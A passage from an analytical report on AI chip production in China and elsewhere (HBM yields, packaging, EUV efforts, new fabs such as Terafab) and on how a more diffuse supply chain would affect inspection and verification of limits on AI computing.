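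These yields greatly reduce the number of stacks each wafer produces. A wafer holds about 520 dies of 11 by 11 mm. At a 30% yield, 156 of them work, which is enough for about 19 stacks of eight dies, and about 14 of those stacks survive assembly. SK Hynix would get about 46 stacks from the same wafer. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to put 30,000 wafers a month into HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. That would produce roughly 400,000 stacks a month, enough for 100,000 of the Ascend 950 model that uses HBM. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip, so this output would come too late for most of 2026's chips.

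In February 2024, XMC, a smaller company in Wuhan, began building an HBM line for 3,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that the line has produced anything. Epoch AI's model nevertheless assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. This assumption barely changes the model's total.

It is unclear who makes the memory that Huawei calls its own HBM, or whether it is HBM at all. Huawei said in 2025 that it would offer two HBM designs of its own, but it has no memory fab and doesn't say who makes them. In March 2026 it launched a card with the Ascend 950PR, one of two versions of the 950, and described the card's 112 GB of memory as HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR more likely uses something close to LPDDR, the type of memory used in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. It points out that the chip's memory is slow for HBM and sits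 too far from the logic dies in a picture said to show the chip. The picture may not be genuine, and Epoch AI says the memory could also be a custom design from CXMT.

Huawei reportedly plans 750,000 of its 950PR chips for 2026, which would be half of its AI chips that year and more than 40% of their combined computing power. If Epoch AI is right about the 950PR's memory, an inspector who identified AI chips by their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would miss every 950PR.

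### Packaging

China is strongest in packaging. Foreign chipmakers have sent assembly work there for decades, and three Chinese companies, JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, have grown large by doing it. China can also still import many of the tools. Epoch AI lists the machines needed to bond one die on top of another and finds that export controls don't cover most of those that create the stack, including wafer bonders. The Dutch company Besi, which makes bonding machines, got 45% of its sales from China at the end of 2025, up from 27% in the first half of that year.

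Huawei needs this strength because it can't expect much improvement from denser transistors. It wants each of its next two generations of AI chips to double performance, mostly by fitting more or larger dies into a package. A bigger package costs more to scrap if it is defective, and it is not clear that Chinese packagers can keep yields high at that size. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It uses LogicFolding in a 2026 phone chip but doesn't plan to use it in an Ascend AI chip until 2030.

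### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, December 2025) reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype, finished in early 2025, fills nearly a whole factory floor. Two people with knowledge of the project said that former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. At the time of the report, it could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. Neither Huawei, which coordinates the companies and institutes involved, nor the Chinese government commented.

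The main weakness is the optics, because the researchers have struggled to get mirrors like Zeiss's. They have taken parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first working prototype to commercial chips. The Chinese team may be quicker, because it knows the approach works and has machines to copy.

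The news since then has been modest. In October 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV machine, but *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) notes that he gave no date. The same month, a startup from Tsinghua University exhibited an EUV light source that it said produced more than 15 W. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, relaying Tom's Hardware, reports that the device was switched off when shown and that nobody has verified the company's claims. ASML introduced sources of about 250 W in 2018 and 2019. A machine with 15 W would take almost 17 times as long to expose each wafer as one with 250 W, and probably longer, because the startup seems to have measured the light at the plasma, before the mirrors lose some of it. The startup's staff expect series production to take another three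 to five years, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), which lists SMIC's investment arm among the backers.

The project also weakens the case for a register of EUV machines based on ASML's sales. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, so the register would not include the Shenzhen prototype. Some of the engineers worked under false names, and the public learned of the machine months after it began running.

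### China's share of the world's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million AI chips for 2026 will have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents it expects from Nvidia. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. The two figures may not be fully independent, because Epoch AI took the number of 950PR chips, half of its total, from a press report.

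Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce, so the national total is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If the world's stock keeps growing at its recent rate, 2026 will add about 33 million. That total is plausible given Nvidia's 23 million and sales of Google's chips, which reached 2 million in the third quarter alone according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. China's share would then be about 3%, and the shares below show how much of it depends on foreign memory.

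| What counts as Chinese output in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Share of 33 million |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips from all Chinese designers | 1.1 million | 3.3% |
| Huawei's chips | 880,000 | 2.7% |
| Huawei's chips with Chinese memory of any kind | 500,000 | 1.5% |
| Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 0.4% |

The third row assumes that the 950PR's memory is Chinese. At the high end of Epoch AI's range, Huawei would reach 6% of Nvidia's output, and China's share would be about 5%. All these figures are based on peak speed, which probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek did not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

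HBM is the main constraint for now. Epoch AI expects the HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before the American controls to run out in 2026, leaving Huawei with what CXMT can make and what smugglers can bring in. By 2028, Chinese HBM alone could support about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, around 1% of what Nvidia will be making. Weak chips would then start to matter more than scarce memory.

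China has more AI computing power than its factories supply. Counting imports, about 10% of the world's new capacity since 2022 has ended up there, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Even a small share of the world's chip output can be enough to exceed a strict limit on training. The 120,000 H100-equivalents in the table's last row are over thirty times what a 90-day run of 10^25 operations needs. China's full output for one year is more than three times what a run of 10^27 operations needs, if the software can keep that many chips busy.

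### The bridge between two fabs

Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings joined by a wafer bridge, an overhead track that carries wafers automatically between them. One building makes advanced logic chips and is on the US Entity List. The other is not on the list, so it can import many tools on the grounds that it makes only older chips. A wafer needs hundreds of processing steps, and the bridge could carry it to the unlisted building for the steps that need an imported tool, then bring it back.

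The evidence is partly inference. Satellite pictures show the buildings, and the bridge makes sharing easy, but Patel and colleagues offer no record of a wafer crossing it for a forbidden purpose. They argue that it would be naive to expect that none has. They found similar neighbours elsewhere. In one case, a company that was free to import built its cleanroom across the street from a listed maker of advanced logic chips. A company could also have tools delivered to a warehouse and move them to any fab later.

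The rule failed because it applied to one building, while production ran through both. A treaty could have the same problem if its inspectors guarded only the advanced fab's exits and counted only its machines. They would underestimate its capacity, because some of the machines it used would be next door, and finished wafers could leave through the neighbour's gate as ordinary chips. Inspectors could draw one boundary around both buildings, as the INF Treaty's monitors did around a whole plant, but the owner would have to declare the connection or the inspectors would have to find it.

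Patel and colleagues argue that exporters should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable. Inspectors would then have to count tools and wafers across the country. Rules based on the name of a process are also weak. In 2023, American regulators changed how they measured the features of memory chips. After this change, CXMT's existing process fell outside the controls, and the company renamed it a 19 nm process.

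### Monitoring with China inside an agreement

China's supply chain is also concentrated. SMIC has been adding advanced capacity in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. Huali is in Shanghai, CXMT is in Hefei and Beijing with a Shanghai fab under construction, and XMC is in Wuhan. Including Huawei's own fabs and the main packaging plants, there might be about fifteen sites, although Huawei's network makes any count uncertain. Thirty inspectors at each site would total about 450 people.

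Inspectors in China would find it harder to trust the records than to reach the sites. Comparing memory makers' records with those of packaging plants is a reliable check only if the companies are independent. In China, a single government could instruct every company in the chain, and four people told Reuters that Huawei takes part in every step from chip design and manufacturing equipment to finished products. Even if Chinese memory shipments matched Chinese packaging records, that would not show that the records were accurate.

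Foreign suppliers could provide some independent evidence of how many wafers China makes. According to SemiAnalysis, SMIC and CXMT still received large amounts of chemicals and materials in 2025 that only foreign companies make. Multi-patterning uses more of the light-sensitive coating called photoresist, since each exposure needs a fresh layer. A monitoring body could compare the amount of photoresist Japanese suppliers sold with the number of wafers China declared. The comparison would be rough, because ordinary chips use the same coatings, and it would become less useful as Chinese suppliers replaced foreign ones.

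Low yields would make it harder to catch a fab that reports good chips as scrap. If a fab achieves a 25% yield and reports 20%, it hides a fifth of its good output. Understating a 65% yield by the same five points would hide about 8%. Yields on a young process also change from month to month, so a poor figure would look normal. Inspectors would have to retest rejects from the start and keep doing so.

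They would also need a wider definition of an AI chip, since the 950PR may have no HBM. The presumption in the American foundry rule would cover that chip, because it applies whether or not a chip has HBM. Chinese phone makers would then need quick clearance for their processors, but they all use the same few production lines, so one office near SMIC could handle much of the work.

### Monitoring with China outside

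Outsiders would have to rely on satellite pictures, customs data, company accounts and teardowns. Teardowns show which processes Chinese fabs have mastered, but only for products on sale. Company accounts leave out the most important information, as CXMT's prospectus does. Estimates of advanced wafer capacity differ by a factor of two and a half, so they are far too imprecise to check a limit.

Records of tool sales would be more useful if they covered where a machine was made as well as who sold it. Patel and colleagues found in 2024 that the American company Lam Research could not legally ship a certain etching chamber from the US to advanced Chinese fabs, but could sell them the same chamber from its factory in Malaysia if no Americans took part.

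Members of an agreement could accept an unmonitored 3% if they kept producing chips themselves, because their own stock would grow much faster, but a cap would change that. If everyone else stopped making AI chips and China kept its 2026 pace for three years, it would add 3.3 million H100-equivalents, about 8% of the September 2026 stock. Without foreign memory, China's output would start lower, but CXMT's expansion would make up some of the difference.

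The members' main remedy would be to cut off equipment and servicing. Patel and colleagues claimed in 2024 that a US ban on supplying or servicing any tool with American content would cripple China's existing advanced fabs within six months. They were arguing for tighter controls, so they may have overstated the effect, and Chinese toolmakers have had two more years to develop replacements.

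## Is chipmaking spreading to more places and companies outside China?

Chipmaking is spreading outside China, but many of the new plants are still planned or under construction. Some belong to companies that inspectors would already be monitoring, such as TSMC. A TSMC fab in Japan, for example, would add a site but no new operator. Others would belong to companies that don't yet make advanced AI chips. Designers and toolmakers are also looking for ways to do without HBM, CoWoS packaging or ASML's machines. An AI chip without HBM could be made through a supply chain that nobody is monitoring.

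The table shows the main projects as of early December 2026.

| Project | Plan | In volume production | What it would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | Ten fabs, two packaging plants | One fab | Packaging at an existing site |
| TSMC, Kumamoto (Japan) | 3 nm chips from 2028 | Older processes only | A leading-edge site |
| TSMC, Texas | 2 nm chips from 2031 | Nothing | A site |
| Samsung, Texas | Tesla's AI6 chip | Nothing confirmed | A site |
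| Rapidus, Japan | 2 nm chips from 2027 | Nothing | A site and an operator |
| Terafab, Texas | Logic, memory and packaging from 2028 | Nothing | A site, perhaps an operator |
| HBM plants in the US and Singapore | Stacking and memory dies | Nothing confirmed | Sites |
| Intel's EMIB packaging | Other designers' AI chips | Intel's own processors | An operator and sites |
| AI chips without HBM | Several designs | Cerebras and Groq chips | A route past the HBM and CoWoS plants |
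| Lithography without ASML | Stamping, X-rays | Nothing for advanced logic | Operators and a route past ASML's records |

### TSMC's plants abroad

In January 2026 Taiwan signed a trade agreement with the US that rewards chipmakers for building in America. According to The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs*, Taiwanese companies must invest at least $250 billion in American production, and the US agreed to cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. A company building an American fab can import 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity from Taiwan tariff-free. Once the fab is running, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its actual output. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, threatened companies that don't build in the US with tariffs of 100%.

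The allowance implies a target. If TSMC had a share *x* of its capacity in the US, it could import 1.5*x* tariff-free, and the rest of its capacity, 1 − *x*, would be in Taiwan. All its Taiwanese output would escape the tariff if

1.5*x* ≥ 1 − *x*, so *x* ≥ 0.4.

Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein, gave the same figure of 40%. TSMC also sells to customers outside the US, so it could avoid the tariffs with a smaller share.

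The US share of TSMC's capacity is still far from 40%. TSMC planned to have 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and below in the US by the early 2030s. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times calculated that this would equal only about 10% of the company's current capacity for all chips.

In July, C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, announced another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said the money would probably pay for four or more plants, including packaging, but gave no firm schedule. TechSpot calculated in *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) that the campus could eventually have ten fabs and two packaging plants.

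Only one of the ten fabs is in production. Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reported that it was making 4 nm chips and contributing to profits. TSMC has finished the second building and plans to start volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). That fab will make 3 nm chips, nearly five years after TSMC began making them in Taiwan. Chen expected the third fab to receive its machines in September 2027 and said TSMC was preparing the ground for the fourth. TSMC scheduled the fifth fab's ground-breaking for 4 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026).

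The chips TSMC makes in Arizona still depend on Taiwan. Jacobs notes in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that when Nvidia's chief executive went to Phoenix to celebrate the company's first AI wafer from the plant, TSMC still had to send it to Taiwan for packaging. MForum.ru's *TSMC планирует построить 12 фабов в Аризоне* (2026), citing unnamed industry sources, expected the first Arizona packaging plant to start volume production only by 2028.

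TSMC is also considering a campus in Texas. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* reports that the company has applied for a tax break worth about $354 million but has not committed to buying the land. The fab would make its first 2 nm chips in 2031, about three years after TSMC expects to start producing the next generation, A14.

The article also estimates that a 2 nm fab making 20,000 wafers a month costs between $25 billion and $35 billion. At that size, ten Arizona fabs would make 200,000 wafers a month. MForum.ru's claim that the Arizona campus would roughly match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan is hard to believe. TSMC expected to make 120,000 wafers a month at 2 nm alone by the end of 2026, according to *Intel, TSMC и Micron отказали Маску в покупке заводов для производства ИИ-чипов* (2026), and it is building 13 more fabs and packaging plants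 in Taiwan, compared with only five or six overseas.

聯合新聞網 reports that TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, is due to start making 3 nm chips in 2028. In January, MForum.ru reported that weak orders were delaying the fab, but by July TSMC was counting it among three new 3 nm plants, so plans for individual fabs can change a lot within a year.

Europe is adding very little advanced chipmaking capacity. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden will make chips for cars and industry. In January 2026, TSMC said construction was going well but the start of production depended on demand, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC accelerates second Arizona fab production to 2027 amid US demand*. Intel cancelled a more advanced fab in Magdeburg in 2025, so its plant in Ireland remains Europe's only leading-edge fab.

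### New plants for memory and packaging

Two of the three HBM makers are also building in new countries. SK Hynix plans to start stacking HBM in Indiana in 2028, using memory dies from its fabs in South Korea. Micron is building an HBM packaging plant in Singapore and a memory fab in Idaho, and plans to expand HBM production in Hiroshima. These projects would extend HBM production from three countries to five, but the same three companies would still make all of it.

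Amkor, one of the OSATs that package chips for other companies, is building a plant in Arizona and plans to start production in 2028. TSMC signed a preliminary agreement in 2024 to use it for CoWoS and other packaging. Once Amkor's plant and TSMC's Arizona plant are both open, some AI chips could be made and packaged without leaving the state. The consultancy Deloitte expects American and European chipmakers to invest in assembly and testing in India, Vietnam and Malaysia, though those plants would probably handle mostly ordinary chips.

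### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus

Samsung is the strongest alternative to TSMC because it can make both the processor and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for an AI chip and package them together itself. In 2024 it announced an order from the Japanese company Preferred Networks to make and package a 2 nm AI chip.

Samsung's largest known order for AI chips is from Tesla. Mint's *Elon Musk says TSMC could join Terafab* says the order is for Tesla's next-generation AI6 chip. Samsung plans to make the chip at a new plant in Taylor, Texas. Jacobs puts Samsung's investment in two fabs there at about $45 billion. How quickly Samsung can supply the chips depends on its 2 nm yield.

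Intel makes advanced processors in volume but has little record in large AI chips. TSMC made Intel's AI accelerator, Gaudi 3. Nvidia agreed in 2025 to invest $5 billion in Intel. Jacobs interprets this investment and the US government's stake in Intel as an attempt to preserve an American alternative to TSMC. The Nvidia deal was for joint products that use Intel's processors, and did not commit Nvidia to making its GPUs in Intel's fabs.

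Rapidus, a company that Japan's government and several large Japanese companies set up in 2022, is trying to go straight to 2 nm with technology from IBM. It made its first working transistors at its Hokkaido plant in 2025 and aims to begin volume production in 2027. According to press reports, it plans to make 6,000 wafers a month at first and about 25,000 a month a year later. Making a working transistor is far easier than making large dies with few defects, and Rapidus has never run a fab at volume. Its known customers are mostly Japanese companies and startups, not the big American designers.

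Wei told analysts in July that customers can't easily switch chipmaking technologies, because it takes about five years to learn a process, test chips on it and build up production. He has an interest in making switching sound slow, and his figure seems to include building the capacity. Moving a design to a process that already works probably takes two or three years. Even so, a designer that hasn't started working with Samsung, Intel or Rapidus by 2027 is unlikely to get many chips from them by 2030.

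### Terafab

The most ambitious new project is Terafab, a plant in Grimes County, Texas, that would make chips for Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX. It would combine logic, memory, packaging and testing on one site. Musk first tried to buy fabs from Intel, TSMC and Micron, but they refused, according to an article citing the South Korean outlet The Elec.

Construction of the $16.8 billion first phase of Elon Musk's chip plant began in October 2026, according to Dodge Construction Network data cited in Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). Total spending could reach $119 billion. Musk aims to make a first test chip at a separate research fab in Austin in mid-2027 and start volume production at the main plant in the second half of 2028. He said these dates had "big error bars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon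 Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026).

Terafab's budget is much smaller than its planned output would require. Industry observers estimate that it could make 100,000 wafers a month by 2030 and a million a month later.

| Spending | Wafers a month at $25–35 billion per 20,000 |
|---|---|
| $16.8 billion (first phase) | about 10,000–13,000 |
| $55 billion (earlier plan for the initial stage) | about 31,000–44,000 |
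| $119 billion (possible total) | about 68,000–95,000 |
| $1.25–1.75 trillion | 1 million |

These figures are optimistic for Terafab, because the same money would also have to pay for memory and packaging. Musk's stated goal is a terawatt of AI computing a year. A million wafers a month, with 20 Rubin GPUs per wafer at about 2 kW each, would provide about half that, even if none of the wafers were used for memory. Morningstar's analysts estimated that matching Terafab's full scale would mean tripling TSMC's effective capacity, according to Asianet Newsable.

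Terafab would also need EUV machines from ASML. If one machine prints about 50,000 wafers a year, 100,000 wafers a month would take 24 machines and a million would take 240. ASML would need more than two years to make 240, even at the higher rate it is considering for 2028. Unofficial sources cited by Tom's Hardware expected Terafab's first EUV machine in mid-2027, about when the test chip is due. Musk has since said that suppliers are speeding up deliveries, but installing and tuning such a machine takes months. His companies plan to have 440,000 Rubin GPUs, made by TSMC, running in one cluster by mid-2027.

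Nobody has settled who would run the plant. Intel joined the project in April 2026 and is expected to license its next process, 14A, to Terafab. In early October, Musk confirmed that he was also talking to TSMC. The journalist Tim Culpan thought TSMC would most likely own and operate the fab while SpaceX invested or promised to buy chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration*. Musk rejected the idea on 7 October, replying that his companies would "build and run the fab" and that TSMC could at most sublease part of it, according to CNA's *Musk says TSMC won't run Terafab AI chip complex*. A week later, Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any fab it was involved in. Observer notes that the two positions don't rule out cooperation, but neither side has announced an agreement.

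Sharing the building would be difficult. Intel's and TSMC's processes need different equipment, and Intel's licence would probably restrict who could work near its technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*. TSMC has some leverage, though. Unlike Intel, Terafab has no broad patent agreement with TSMC, so chips made there with Intel's process might infringe TSMC's patents.

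Terafab would be one more TSMC site if TSMC ran it. If Musk's companies ran it, they would design, make and use their own chips, and no outside customer or supplier would have records to compare with theirs.

### AI chips without HBM or CoWoS

Some AI chips already use neither HBM nor CoWoS. Groq's first processor had only 230 MB of memory, all of it on the logic die. GlobalFoundries made it in the US on a 14 nm process, so it didn't use a leading-edge fab either. It would take about 1,250 of these chips to match the 288 GB of HBM on one Rubin GPU. Groq could link hundreds of them to run a model quickly, but training a large model would take far more, because training has to store several times as much data as running the model does.

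Cerebras makes a single chip from each wafer, with 44 GB of memory spread across it. Customers have trained language models on Cerebras machines, which makes this design a more realistic way to train without HBM. TSMC makes the wafers at 5 nm, so a count at the fab would include them, but they never go to a CoWoS line.

Other designers use the cheaper memory found in phones or graphics cards. In 2025 Qualcomm announced the AI200 for 2026, with 768 GB of phone-type memory per card, and Intel announced an AI chip with similar memory. Tesla's car chips also use ordinary memory. Huawei's 950PR may do the same in China.

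The main drawback is speed. To write one piece of text, a chip has to read all the model's active parameters from memory. If they take up *M* bytes and the memory can deliver *B* bytes a second, one chip writing for a single user can produce at most

*B* / *M* pieces a second.

A Rubin GPU reads about 20 terabytes a second from memory, so with a model that has 100 GB of active parameters it could write up to 200 pieces of text a second. A chip whose memory delivers 1 terabyte a second could write up to ten. Slow memory hurts training less, because the chip applies each set of parameters to thousands of pieces of text at once. Still, the leading developers' known training runs have used chips with HBM, and the main AI chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon have it too, so chips without HBM probably provide only a small share of the world's AI computing power today. A long HBM shortage would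 encourage more designers to try them.

### Rivals to CoWoS

Intel's packaging method, EMIB, is the closest alternative to CoWoS. CoWoS puts fine wiring under all the chips, while EMIB puts small silicon bridges in the base of the package only where two chips exchange data. This saves silicon and makes large packages easier to build. A newer version, EMIB-T, also carries power up through the bridges, which helps with the latest HBM.

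Intel has used its EMIB packaging method in volume for years in its own server processors, but the method is less established for other companies' large AI chips. Intel packages chips in New Mexico, and Amkor has agreed to use EMIB at a plant in South Korea. With these plants, inspectors would have packaging sites outside Taiwan and a second company to audit that already has working lines.

Wei welcomed the competition in July, because TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. If Intel packaged more chips, TSMC could sell more wafers. But in October he said that CoWoS remained customers' first choice and that he didn't want to leave business for others. TSMC is also developing packaging on rectangular panels instead of round wafers. A panel 310 mm on each side could hold 25 packages the size of Nvidia's B300, compared with 16 on a wafer, which would increase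 output without adding an operator.

### Machines to replace ASML's

Canon has come closest to selling an alternative to ASML's EUV machines. Its nanoimprint machine, launched in 2023, presses a patterned mask into a liquid coating on the wafer like a stamp, then hardens the coating with ultraviolet light. It needs no EUV light or complex mirrors, and Canon says it can print lines 14 nm wide. But because the mask touches the wafer, a stray particle can spoil the pattern and damage the mask. Aligning dozens of layers is also hard. Memory makers have tested the method because memory chips can tolerate some defects, but no chipmaker has announced using it to mass-produce advanced logic chips.

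The American startup Substrate claims to have printed very fine patterns with X-rays and wants to run its own fabs, with production from 2028. It hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to check the claim. IBM and others spent years on X-ray lithography in the 1980s and 1990s before giving it up. If Substrate succeeded, its fabs would not appear in ASML's sales records.

Another American startup, xLight, wants to make EUV light with a particle accelerator. The US Commerce Department said in December 2025 that it would invest up to $150 million in the company. xLight's light source would feed ASML's machines, so it might replace the part Cymer makes but not ASML. Every fab planned by TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Rapidus and Terafab relies on ASML for EUV.

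### How concentrated will production be in 2030?

Most published forecasts show Taiwan staying dominant. Jacobs reports that projects already under way should raise American chip capacity by about 50% by 2030, but that the US would still have only about 10% of world output. That figure covers all chips, not just advanced ones. Deloitte expects production below 5 nm to keep growing mainly in the US, Taiwan and South Korea.

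A rough calculation for 5 nm and below gives a similar result. If TSMC made 90% of the 320,000 wafers the world produced each month in 2025, it made about 290,000, perhaps 20,000 of them in Arizona. Adding 120,000 at 2 nm to the 270,000 made in Taiwan gives about 390,000 there at the end of 2026. By 2030 TSMC might have five fabs running in Arizona and one in Kumamoto, each making 20,000 wafers a month, for a total of 120,000. Its overseas plants would then have 24% of its advanced capacity if Taiwan added none after 2026, and 19% if Taiwan added another 120,000.

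TSMC would also keep most of the market if it reached that larger total of 630,000 wafers, Samsung and Intel doubled their combined output to about 60,000, and Rapidus made 25,000. TSMC's share would be about 86% if Terafab made the 13,000 wafers that its first-phase budget might buy, and about 77% if Terafab made 100,000.

The number of sites would grow faster than the number of companies. Kumamoto, Taylor, Terafab and Rapidus would raise the number of leading-edge logic sites from about nine to thirteen. HBM sites could increase from about seven to ten, and advanced packaging sites from five in Taiwan to about nine across Taiwan, the US and South Korea.

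TSMC is most likely to lose share in packaging by 2030, because Intel, Samsung and Amkor already have working lines and customers can't get enough CoWoS. HBM will probably still come from the same three companies outside China, unless Terafab makes its own. A competitor to ASML is the least likely change, since no leading chipmaker is yet known to use a rival's machine for advanced logic.

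## How would a more diffuse supply chain change what can be verified?

How much harder verification becomes depends on who owns the new plants and who makes their machines. The table compares three cases: existing companies opening more sites, new companies entering the business, and a second supply chain that makes its own lithography machines.

| Monitoring step | More sites, same companies | More companies | Second chain, own lithography |
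|---|---|---|---|
| Counting at the exits | Costs more | Costs more | Works only if the host government joins |
| Serial numbers and custody records | Works | Works once each company adopts the scheme | Works only if the host government joins |
| Matching memory shipments to packages | Costs more | Fails where one company makes both | Fails if one government directs both |
| Register of EUV machines from ASML's sales | Works | Works | Fails |
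| Cutting off servicing as a penalty | Works | Works | Fails |
| Estimating output from company accounts | Works roughly | Gets rougher | Mostly fails |

### More sites, same companies

The most likely change by 2030 is an increase in the number of sites, mostly under companies that inspectors would already be auditing. On the estimates above, logic, HBM and packaging sites outside China could grow from about 21 to 32. With 30 inspectors at each site, the total would rise from 630 to 960. If each inspector cost $300,000 a year, they would cost under $300 million a year in total, or about 0.2% of TSMC's annual revenue.

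Shipments between sites are a bigger problem. Nine logic sites, seven HBM sites and five packaging sites allow 315 combinations, and the 2030 numbers (13, 10 and 9) allow 1,170. Most of those combinations will never be used, but inspectors would have to match shipments with receipts on every route that is. More dies and memory would also be in transit on the day of a stock-take.

Each new site is also another place to cheat. If a cheat at any one site has a chance *p* of going undetected, and *n* sites are independent of each other, the chance that at least one succeeds is

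1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each site has a 2% chance of undetected cheating, independent of the others, the chance of undetected cheating at one or more sites is about 10% for 5 sites, 35% for 21, 48% for 32 and 64% for 50. To hold that risk at 10% with 50 sites, inspectors would need to cut the chance per site to about 0.2%. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often cheating at a chip plant would go unnoticed.

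The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because it fits fifty separate cheaters better than a single government. If cheating had a 2% chance of success at each of fifty sites, a government that tried it at all of them should expect inspectors to catch it at 49. If it tried at only one, its chance would be 2% however many sites there were. But the government would choose the site. Suppose cheating has a 1% chance of success at 49 sites and a 30% chance at the fiftieth, perhaps because the plant is new and half its cameras don't work yet. The average is below 2%, but a government that knows about the cameras has a 30% chance. More sites matter mainly because they make it more likely that one is very weak.

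Sites can also fail together. If every plant uses the same seals and somebody learns to fake them, the amount that can go missing grows with the number of plants. Even the 2% might depend on failures being independent. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification for AI computing. If each layer independently missed half of all violations, all six together would miss about 1.6%. But three of the six (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) depend largely on people, and a government that frightened its engineers into silence could weaken all three. If those three always failed together, the six layers would miss about 6%.

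Some kinds of cheating, however, need more than one plant. A hidden packaging line needs undeclared dies from a logic site and undeclared stacks from a memory site. Under the same assumptions, the chance that both diversions succeed somewhere is about 2% with today's sites and 4% with those of 2030. Stealing finished chips by reporting them as scrap needs only one plant, so the higher figures apply.

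### New companies

Inspectors would know much less about a new company's normal output. TSMC has years of yield data for each process, while a newcomer like Rapidus has none, so Rapidus could more easily pass off good dies as scrap.

Where one company makes both the memory and the packages, as Samsung already does and Terafab might, inspectors cannot check its records against a separate supplier's. They would have to count the memory themselves as it moves between buildings.

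New companies might also keep different kinds of records, and they might not publish revenue by process node as TSMC does. They would train thousands more people to run advanced lines, and some of those people would later work elsewhere.

One advantage of a more diffuse supply chain is that tracking would be easier to enforce. MIRI's draft treaty would halt any plant where tracking doesn't work, but the treaty's technical body could hardly do that to TSMC while it packages nearly all the world's AI chips. If Intel, Samsung and Amkor also packaged many AI chips, the body could close one company's lines while the others kept running. A single host government's refusal, or a war over Taiwan, would also do less damage to the supply.

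### A second chain with its own lithography

A country that builds its own lithography machines doesn't appear in ASML's sales records, doesn't order spare mirrors from Zeiss and isn't vulnerable to a ban on servicing. Inspectors could still count chips at its factory gates if its government let them in, but outsiders would lose the checks that don't need the government's permission.

China is the only country that seems to be trying to build a full chain of this kind. CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* dates the start of EUV research to the 1980s, more than thirty years before ASML shipped a machine for volume production. China has existing machines to copy, but it is still unlikely to have a commercial EUV machine of its own before 2030.

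CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) argued that the bigger threat was China's easy access to older lithography equipment, which can still make advanced AI chips. SemiAnalysis has forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity will reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, which is at the high end of a wide range of forecasts. At the 12 H100-equivalents per wafer estimated above for Huawei's newest chips, 80,000 wafers a month would supply about 11.5 million H100-equivalents a year, a third of what the world is adding in 2026. The real number will be far lower because phone chips take up some of the capacity and memory is in short supply.

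That chain is only partly independent, because most of its DUV machines came from ASML and Nikon, which know roughly how many they sold. The register would become much less useful if Chinese companies began making good DUV machines, which is probably easier than making EUV ones. SMIC was reportedly testing a Chinese DUV machine in 2025.

### What would give away a hidden fab?

A state could also try to build a fab in secret. Wasil and colleagues list hidden manufacturing capacity as a way to evade fab inspections, and local production and older chips as ways to defeat customs checks. The table shows the estimated signs that a 7 nm-class plant without EUV would leave at two sizes, using rules of thumb of 3,000 kWh of electricity and 8,000 litres of water per wafer.

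| Sign | 20,000 wafers a month | 1,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| DUV machines for the finest layers | About 11 | 1 |
| Electricity | About 80 MW | About 4 MW, probably more |
| Water | 5 million litres a day | 270,000 litres a day, what about 1,800 people use at home |
| Staff | About 2,000 | A few hundred |
| Chemicals | Regular bulk deliveries | Orders like those of a large laboratory |

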